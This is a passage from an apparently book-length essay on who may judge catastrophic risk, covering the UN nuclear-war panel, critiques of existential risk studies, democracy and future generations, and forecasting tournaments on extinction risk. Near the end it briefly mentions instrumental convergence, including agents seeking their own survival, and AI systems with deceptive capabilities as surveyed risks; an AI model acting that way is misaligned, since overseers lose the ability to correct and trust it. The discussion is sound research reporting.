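The panel is well placed to examine that dispute. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists 21 people, including Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, the laboratory behind the lower estimate of soot, and Georgiy Stenchikov, who worked with Alan Robock on the 2007 calculations. The panel also includes Zhao Wuwen, from the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, and Sébastien Philippe, who advises the members of the ban treaty. Member states and the public could nominate candidates, and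 the Secretary-General chose the members.

The panel first met in September 2025 and elected Masao Tomonaga, a doctor and Nagasaki survivor, as one of its deputy chairs. Jiji Press' *U.N. Nuclear War Panel Launched with Hibakusha as Deputy Chair* quotes him as hoping to show "through the power of science, that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". This was unfortunate to say before the research had begun. Even the estimate of more than five billion deaths from famine would leave many survivors, and a scientist who announces the result in advance gives opponents a reason to discount it. The city manager of Cambridge avoided this problem by keeping scientists already committed to a position off his board. Tomonaga is only one of 21 members, though, and several of the others are likely to want a different answer.

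The chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, has been more careful, though she also looks beyond the mandate. She told a meeting in April 2026 that the findings could help "to identify practical steps for reducing risk of nuclear war", according to Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026). The panel held further sessions in Geneva that September as it worked towards its 2027 report, according to the timetable in UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026).

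UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* states that the panel must take input from affected communities, civil society and international organizations, but affected communities have no seats of their own on the panel. At a consultation the panel held in New York on 30 April 2026, participants urged it to include affected communities and Indigenous perspectives. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) lists the participants as governments, scientists, international organizations, civil society and disarmament specialists. It doesn't mention survivors or people from test areas, though some may have come with the civil society groups.

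This arrangement seems reasonable for a panel on climate, radiation and food supply, as long as the panel uses what it receives. People from Semipalatinsk or the Marshall Islands can tell it which illnesses, evacuations and lost livelihoods to look for, and much of that never reached a medical journal. Little time is left to hear from the hibakusha, whose average age is 86.6, according to an expert quoted in *Japonya'da nükleer karşıtları, atom bombası mağduru "hibakuşaların" sesinin yeterince duyulmadığını savunuyor* (Mercan, 2026). The typical living survivor was therefore about five years old in August 1945. Tomonaga was two, and most of what he can tell the panel comes from his career treating other survivors.

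## Who may say what humanity's future should be

Nobody can speak about humanity's future from experience, as survivors can about nuclear weapons. Much of the academic writing on which futures to hope for or fear has come from existential risk studies, a small field based mainly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Democratising Risk*, a December 2021 paper by two of its own members, argued that the field's leading approach was morally unrepresentative, methodologically flawed and risky to rely on (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

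### Values inside a definition

In a revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace this "techno-utopian approach" to three beliefs: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see great value in people becoming, or giving way to, beings with longer lives and greater abilities. Total utilitarians think we should maximize the sum of well-being, no matter who has it or when. Strong longtermists think effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. Anyone who holds all three beliefs will put great value on a technologically advanced civilization spread across space, and will see failing to achieve it as a catastrophe. Few authors accept every part of this approach, and some reviewers denied that it existed. Cremer and Kemp call it an ideal type, like capitalism, which takes a different form in every capitalist country.

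In 2013 Bostrom sorted existential risks into four kinds, one of which is that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Suppose there are two possible futures. In one, a nuclear war kills everyone this century. In the other, a billion people at a time live on Earth, sustainably and fairly, for a billion years, without major technological progress. If each person lives for 100 years, the second future contains 10¹⁶ lives (10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100). How the two compare depends on what one counts:

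| What counts as the loss | Extinction this century | A billion years without major progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lives missing from the 10⁵⁸ that Bostrom thinks simulated minds could reach | All | All but one part in 10⁴² |
| Lives missing from the 10¹⁶ that Earth could support | Almost all | None |
| People alive today whom the disaster kills | About 8 billion | None |

Bostrom's definition puts both futures in the same class. Cremer and Kemp slightly overstate this when they say that it treats them as morally equivalent, since two outcomes can belong to the same class without being equally bad. But anyone who uses the first row's method of counting ought to dread the peaceful billion years almost as much as the war. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose view is closer to the third row, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because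 it would prevent future people from existing. People may agree on every forecast and still disagree about which row to use.

The choice affects policy because anyone who sees permanent stagnation as a catastrophe will be reluctant to ban dangerous technologies. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers in the field seldom take bans seriously. These researchers prefer to speed up protective inventions and slow down hazardous ones, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can do this reliably. They cite weather modification as evidence that states can stop developing a technology, since a 1976 treaty against its hostile use seems to have curtailed research.

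Toby Ord tried to avoid assuming a particular vision of the future. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defined an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and proposed that people work out together what that potential is once they have made themselves safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell what threatens our potential until we know what it is. That is true of only some risks. An asteroid that killed everyone would end every possible future, so people who agree on little else can agree to deflect it. A permanent return to life without farming or industry is harder to classify. Ord counts it as an existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp say that people who value freedom or equality more than technology might not. One reader of *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer's online post announcing their paper, objected that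 nearly half of all children would die in such a world. That would trouble people with many different values, so the disagreement may be narrower than Cremer and Kemp suppose.

The definition also causes plain misunderstandings. Journalists often report Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and dystopia. Cremer and Kemp would therefore separate four subjects:

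- what could cause human extinction, and how likely that is
- what could cause a lesser global catastrophe, and how likely that is
- whether extinction would be bad, and why
- what kinds of society are worth having

Scientists can work on the first two without waiting for philosophers to settle the others.

### Why the field's membership matters

Cremer and Kemp think that few people share the field's moral views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes total utilitarianism. Of the 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a 2007 survey, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Wealthy donors paid for much of the research, and its ideas had reached a British prime minister and a report by the UN Secretary-General. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that rare views can be correct, but they worry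 that a small group that might be wrong about values is advising governments on risks that everyone would bear.

They were particularly alarmed by Bostrom's 2019 suggestion that if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilization, survival might require worldwide surveillance, perhaps with cameras and microphones that everybody had to wear. An aspiring autocrat could easily use his argument without that condition.

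Cremer and Kemp also distrust the field's calculations. They think ordinary citizens would never sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's long-term prospects, and they want the public to act as a check on experts who might. But anyone who counts possible future lives equally with present ones faces this problem, even if they reject visions of space travel and simulated minds. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, all of them on Earth, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives on average, which is more than the number of people now alive.

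Their remedy is to recruit researchers with different backgrounds and values, state moral assumptions openly, and put policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies, in which lay people hear evidence and deliberate, and then to a wider public. They claim this would also make the field more accurate, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. Hong and Page's result may support bringing more disciplines into a forecast of famine after a nuclear war. But everyone in their model agrees on what counts as a better solution, so the result doesn't show who should choose between futures when people disagree about which is better.

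It is also hard to find out what the public wants. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2019 study in which Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people about two catastrophes, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought going from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead. When the researchers described a long and wonderful future if humanity survived, about three-quarters thought so. Cremer and Kemp prefer deliberation to surveys alone, but an assembly also needs a briefing, and whoever writes it could change the result just as much.

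In the same online post, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared offending donors. Several people who made funding decisions replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. Even if it wasn't, agreement in a field is weaker evidence when some members are afraid to disagree.

### Climate scientists, abolitionists and posterity

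Critics pointed out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, is unrepresentative too. Its authors are highly educated, disproportionately Western and male, and probably greener than the average voter, yet few people want a citizens' assembly to replace them. Cremer answered that the paper had never proposed replacing experts with citizens, and that many countries hold climate assemblies alongside the panel's work. The panel also leaves governments to decide how much warming is acceptable. They set the goals of 1.5 and 2°C in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and the panel reports what meeting or missing them would involve. Existential risk studies has no such division of labour, because its central definition already includes a judgement about which futures are unacceptable. The comparison does weaken Cremer and Kemp's case for more representative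 researchers, at least on factual questions, because if one unrepresentative group can estimate warming well, another can presumably estimate the chance of a pandemic.

Other critics said that an argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it, and that majorities have often been badly wrong. Benjamin Lay condemned slavery in the 1730s, when most people around him accepted it. A defender of the paper replied that reformers like Jeremy Bentham argued against their own privileges, whereas the techno-utopian view suits the billionaires who fund it. Self-interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. A better reply is that Lay could only persuade people, which nobody denies existential risk scholars may do. Cremer and Kemp object to experts who influence governments before the public has considered their advice. But abolitionists also lobbied governments,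 so it is hard to say exactly where persuasion should stop.

Majorities may also neglect people who aren't born yet. A commenter on Cremer's post complained that the paper never mentions how hard it is to include future generations in a democracy. If those generations count, a vote among the living is a vote by a small minority with an interest in the outcome. Cremer and Kemp argue that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. They say that surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons, and that climate assemblies have recommended far-reaching measures. The claim about nuclear weapons is doubtful, since most of the uninformed respondents in Koch and Wells's experiment said they would approve of a nuclear strike. Cremer and Kemp add that voters do not want to die in a catastrophe themselves. That is a good reason to trust them on dangers that might arrive in their lifetimes,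 but not on a policy that brings benefits now and risks in 200 years.

### Worlds that have already ended

It is also unclear whose losses count as humanity's. In his 2002 article, Bostrom gave the annihilation of several American Indian nations as an example of a terminal but local risk. He wrote that for humankind as a whole, even the worst past catastrophes were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods call this position callous in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, and complain that the field ignores Indigenous writing about genocide.

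The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured what many others most dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, drastic relocation and cultural disintegration. Lawrence Gross, an Anishinaabe scholar of religion, describes Native Americans as people living after an apocalypse. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people in the Americas, roughly 90% of the population, had died by 1600, largely from diseases that Europeans brought.

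Bostrom could fairly reply that a distinction of scale is not a judgment of worth, and that surviving the end of one's own society gives little evidence about whether everyone will die. Schuster and Woods also stretch the definition when they suggest that genocide fits it because the killers seek to permanently remove some ways of being human. On that reading, the definition would cover the loss of almost any culture.

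But a civilization that had destroyed every culture except one could still be technologically mature and contain vast numbers of happy people. Whether it had fulfilled humanity's potential would depend on whether the lost cultures were part of that potential, which counting lives can't settle. Whyte's point also matters to the factual study of risk, because scholars call a collapse existential only if humanity never recovers, and communities that rebuilt after losing most of their members know something about what recovery takes.

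### Whether democracy is negotiable

If voters neglect the distant future, one might ask whether they should all have an equal say. Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential risk and equal political liberty*, defend a cautious version of this thought, using premises from John Rawls. Rawls held that justice requires equal basic liberties, including an equal vote. He asked which principles people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, knowing general facts about the world but not who they would be or which generation they would belong to. Porter and Gibbons argue as follows:

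1. People behind the veil must choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
2. No generation would want earlier ones to have followed principles that endangered its existence, so the choosers care greatly about existential risk.
3. Most voters know little about policy and have little incentive to reason carefully about it, and elections reward politicians who favour the short term. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always minimizes existential risk.
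4. Nobody knows which political system would.
5. So the choosers have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, and to permit experiments with other systems.

The conclusion covers only experiments that respect freedom of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and Rawls's other requirements, which rule out dictatorship. Porter and Gibbons also say their reason may not be decisive, because they have not weighed it against every argument for democracy, such as its importance for self-respect. The systems they have in mind include epistocracy, or rule by the better informed, and legislatures chosen by lottery. They class lotteries as non-democratic because they define democracy by equal voting rights. Cremer and Kemp, who follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore, would count a well-run lottery as democratic, so both pairs could support one.

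The fifth step is the weakest. We can't show that any liberty always minimizes existential risk. Free speech lets a biologist publish instructions for making a dangerous virus, so by the same reasoning we have a reason not to require it. Porter and Gibbons accept that the argument might also defeat other requirements. But if it works against almost any liberty, we learn little from it about democracy in particular.

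They compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. A gambler who hasn't seen the other horses still has reason to doubt that this one will win. But the gambler can lose only the stake, while a failed political experiment may be impossible to end, because the people in charge may refuse to give up power. Porter and Gibbons themselves count permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that democracy leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that an alternative has a 30% chance of lowering it to 8%, a 10% chance of hardening into a tyranny that raises it to 20%, and otherwise changes nothing:

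0.3 × 8% + 0.6 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 10.4%

On these invented figures, the experiment makes things worse. If the chance of tyranny were only 2%, the average risk would fall to 9.6% and the experiment would be worth trying. The argument therefore works only if there is some reason to expect the lower figure. Porter and Gibbons can answer that their other requirements forbid tyranny, but citizens without an equal vote have lost one of the main ways to enforce those requirements.

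Nobody can compare political systems by their record on human extinction, so Porter and Gibbons would judge them by how informed, rational and far-sighted their decisions are in general. They do not deny that today's democracies outperform today's mostly authoritarian alternatives, but they note that many scholars credit liberal institutions for this rather than elections.

María Pía Méndez has argued that an electorate of well-informed people would not know what other citizens want if its members were too alike. Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, replied that this gap in their knowledge is less serious than it looks, and Méndez (2023) answered him in *The Severity of the Information Gap Problem for Epistocracy*. The gap matters a great deal for deciding what risk is acceptable, though hardly at all for estimating the chance of an asteroid strike.

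### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

Some people claim to speak for posterity directly. Ord writes that once humanity reaches safety "we will have time to think", and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is. The Saami Council could claim to speak for the Saami partly because living Saami can contradict it. Unborn people can't contradict or dismiss a representative, so the representative's authority has to come from another source. Understanding their interests well isn't enough, since inferring authority from expertise is what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. Living people can appoint a representative by law, but they would also set the terms and could withdraw the appointment.

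In 2015 Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom ministers appoint for seven years. The commissioner can review the work of public bodies and make recommendations, but can't veto their decisions. Public bodies need a good reason to ignore the recommendations. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway around Newport. In 2019 the first minister cancelled it, citing its cost and the environmental damage. Howe's objection may have helped, but an elected politician made the decision and had to defend it to voters.

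Israel's Commission for Future Generations, set up in 2001, had the power to delay bills to examine them. Parliament appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later abolished the office. In 2012 Hungary demoted its independent ombudsman for future generations to a deputy.

These cases support part of an argument by the philosophers Gregory and Maheshwari against institutional longtermism. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, define this as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority when people build or shape institutions. Gregory and Maheshwari argue that a body able to act on this view would have to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, rely on experts, resist popular pressure and put future people's interests first. Its officials would be accountable only to their own interpretation of what future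 people want. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that this arrangement might be worthwhile, but deny that it would still be democracy.

Their case against irreversible decisions is less convincing. They argue that each generation should be free to choose its own course, but a generation that never exists can't choose one. A rule that is hard to repeal can also protect later choices, as a constitutional ban on cancelling elections does. That may justify entrenching a few safeguards against irreversible harm, but not letting officials pick a particular future, such as settling other planets, for descendants who may not want it.

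It is odd to demand even a safeguard against extinction on behalf of future people, because those people will exist only if the argument for it succeeds. By contrast, someone who asks for clean rivers can speak for whoever will exist, since almost all of them will want clean rivers. Whether merely possible people have an interest in existing is a disputed moral question, so on this point a self-appointed representative has no better claim to be heard than anyone else with a moral view.

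In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines held that children could sue for themselves and for future generations, because each generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next. The children, with their parents and the lawyer Antonio Oposa, had sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, to cancel the country's logging licences. By their figures, the rainforest had shrunk from 16 million hectares to 1.2 million in about 25 years. They could probably also have shown a credible threat of harm to themselves, as the American judges in the Sancho case required, since loggers were already felling the forests they would grow up with. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan has argued that the court did not need to rule on future generations and that its decision achieved little. The case went back for trial, and the plaintiffs did not pursue it to a verdict.

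In 2014 Marvic Leonen, one of the court's justices, warned that people who sue for the unborn may bind them to arguments they would have rejected. He would allow such suits only under strict conditions, including that nobody represented, living or unborn, could have a conflicting interest, and that a catastrophe was imminent. A suit to keep the air breathable would probably meet the first condition, but a suit to save a forest might not, because some descendants might have preferred schools paid for by selling the timber. The imminence condition would rule out suits over most existential risks until very late.

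## Testing whether experts forecast existential risk better

Specialists in nuclear war, pandemics or artificial intelligence can ask to be believed about the likelihood of human extinction because they study the dangers. Superforecasters can point instead to a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers identified the first superforecasters in the early 2010s, in a competition held by an American intelligence research agency. They recruited thousands of volunteers to predict world events and gave the name to the most accurate 2% each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

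### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the organizers, described its four stages in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

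1. Each participant made forecasts in private.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers combined the two kinds of team, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

The organizers paid bonuses for accuracy and for the explanations that teammates found most useful, and the participants wrote more than five million words. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported the headline medians, and a later post by the institute and Rose Hadshar gave more detail on particular dangers.

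| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that danger. The two groups agree in the last row, where both had a rate to start from because geologists and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The experts were therefore not gloomier about everything. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that a general view of how fragile the world is explains part of the disagreement.

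Four months of argument changed little. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the experts' figure went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger put little weight on this narrowing because news during those months may have caused it. In some of the less promising exchanges, an expert would cite the estimates in Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster would answer that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Participants later complained of slow written exchanges with teammates they knew only by username.

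Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence confirming what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

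The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group and closer supervision. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at about 25%. Karger thought the two sides understood each other's arguments well after 50 to 100 hours of work each, but their forecasts hardly changed. They also looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would bring their forecasts closer. The best one would close only about one percentage point of the gap, on average.

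Much of their disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave AI roughly a 90% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Such an outcome could be extinction, or the loss of half the population along with a large fall in well-being.

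Neither the experts nor the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were representative of their groups. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated extinction from AI as a priority. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger suspected that the most worried experts were too busy working on the dangers to join. Three superforecasters told him they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong.

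### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasting competitions often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Over a few hundred questions, these scores separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

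Extinction by 2100 is a single question, and nobody will know the answer until 2100. Suppose that one group puts the risk at 1% and another at 6%, as the superforecasters and experts did, and that humanity survives. The first group had given survival a probability of 0.99 and the second had given it 0.94, so the strength of the evidence for the first group is:

0.99 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 1.05

If humanity survives to 2100, an observer who had thought the superforecasters and the experts equally likely to be right would give the superforecasters a 51.3% chance. Even to favour them by 20 to 1, which is not overwhelming, the observer would need to see 58 separate humanities all survive to 2100. Extinction would favour the experts by six to one, but nobody would be alive to observe it. Lesser catastrophes are only slightly more informative. A century without one would favour the superforecasters' forecast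 of 9% over the experts' 20% by 0.91 to 0.80, or about 1.14 to 1.

The incentive problem is more serious than the statistical one. An organizer can pay forecasters only if humanity survives, and then the best score goes to whoever forecast zero risk. A forecaster who believed the risk was 30% would still earn the most by reporting zero. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

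People also handle very small probabilities poorly. Morris, who wrote up the organizers' lessons with the institute, notes that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but exaggerate it when asked to think about it. In a survey of the public for the tournament, several hundred people first gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. After the researchers showed the same people the odds of some known rare events, such as death by lightning at about one in 300,000, their medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause.

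The first of those answers had fallen by a factor of 600,000. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest figure that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and taken the number from the list. In 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect, because experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandth of the effect on the public, a factor of 600, would be much larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups on AI.

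Researchers can test different ways of asking for forecasts on rare events whose frequency is known. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. Experiments like this can show which way of asking produces the most accurate estimates for such events, but applying the results to extinction assumes that people make the same mistakes about events that have never happened.

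### Forecasts that have come due

The most obvious alternative to waiting until 2100 is to check forecasts on short-range questions. By 2025 the organizers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

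| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than a century of survival could provide for either group. Multiplying the four ratios together would be wrong, because faster progress in language models contributed to all four results. Still, the experts clearly did better at forecasting the speed of AI progress.

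The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters had, and there their forecasts were closer to the outcome. Their AI results may therefore owe something to a general optimism about technology as well as to knowledge of AI.

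Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that assumed no change or continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

The organizers had hoped to learn whose long-range views deserved more trust, but the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the least accurate. Part of the reason, Morris explains, is that worried and unworried people had often made similar forecasts for the next few years, so the results couldn't distinguish between them. Even if one group had clearly been more accurate, trusting its long-range views would have meant assuming that whatever makes someone accurate over two years also works over eighty, and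 on events without precedent. A forecaster can correctly predict next year's test scores without knowing anything about whether governments would control a dangerous system.

More answers are due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area. The superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1%, and the experts put it at 9%.

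The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest results on the long-term outlook, from answers collected in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that it would arrive before 2100. Assuming it arrives, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

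In the 2022 tournament, which defined advanced AI differently, the superforecasters' date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but superforecasters also raised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did between 2025 and 2026 on the same panel's ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040. As good forecasters should, they seem to have noticed that they were too slow.

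AI progress was already outpacing some of the new forecasts. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long software tasks can be, in hours of human work, before a system's success rate falls below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and both groups expected about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But faster progress alone isn't enough to judge how likely extinction is, since the sceptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI this century.

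### Predicting the other forecasters

For questions about dates after 2030, the tournament used a second substitute, reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closest predictions earned the best scores, which the organizers could calculate immediately.

The method assumes that the others are trying to find the truth and are fairly good at it. If so, a person who wants to predict their answer should try to find the truth too. The method fails when everybody makes the same mistake. A Victorian doctor who predicted that his colleagues would blame disease on bad air would have scored very well, even though that explanation was wrong.

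The tournament's best scorers gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, and the top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This seems to be weak support for optimism, because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters also outscored the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, not at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have already known each other's opinions.

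Questions of this kind are also easy to misreport. Panelists answering the AGI question forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they are predicting other people's judgment as well as technology. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, the institute had to revise its first report after a reader found an error involving a similarly framed question.

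A government may not need to know which group is right. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction from AI means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. Any precaution justified at the lower figure is also justified at the higher one. The participants agreed more about priorities than about odds. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among different dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. But if a policy is worthwhile only at 3%, the decision depends on which experts the government trusts, and Karger advises anyone in that position to be less confident about the policy.

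### Surveys of AI specialists

People debating whether to believe AI researchers often cite surveys of them. These surveys include more people than the tournament's group of about 30 AI experts, but respondents seldom have to defend their answers or have them scored.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine learning experience how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values. Scalable oversight covers ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

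| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results contradict this. They show that 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. Even so, many machine learning researchers are novices in this part of the subject, and the safety researchers in the sample knew slightly less than the others about machine learning. If the risk from AI is a hybridized question, as it seems to be, both groups are partly outsiders.

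People who knew the safety ideas were also less likely to think that others overstate the risks. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. But the link is weak. The correlation for instrumental convergence is −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Nor does the correlation settle whether the risks are overstated.

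The sample is a bigger problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer, so the survey can't establish what share of the profession holds any view. It does show how much the answers depend on the wording of the question. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both.

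Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger group for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they asked 272 international experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. The experts thought five risks would still exceed 10% with practical safeguards in place.

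These percentages are for much smaller catastrophes than the tournament's, though they look far more alarming. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, whereas the tournament's catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people.

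A reader also cannot add the risks together. If all 24 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 89%. If they were different descriptions of the same few disasters, the chance could be little more than 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues say that the categories overlap and that the figures summarize what experts believe, not how often catastrophes happen.

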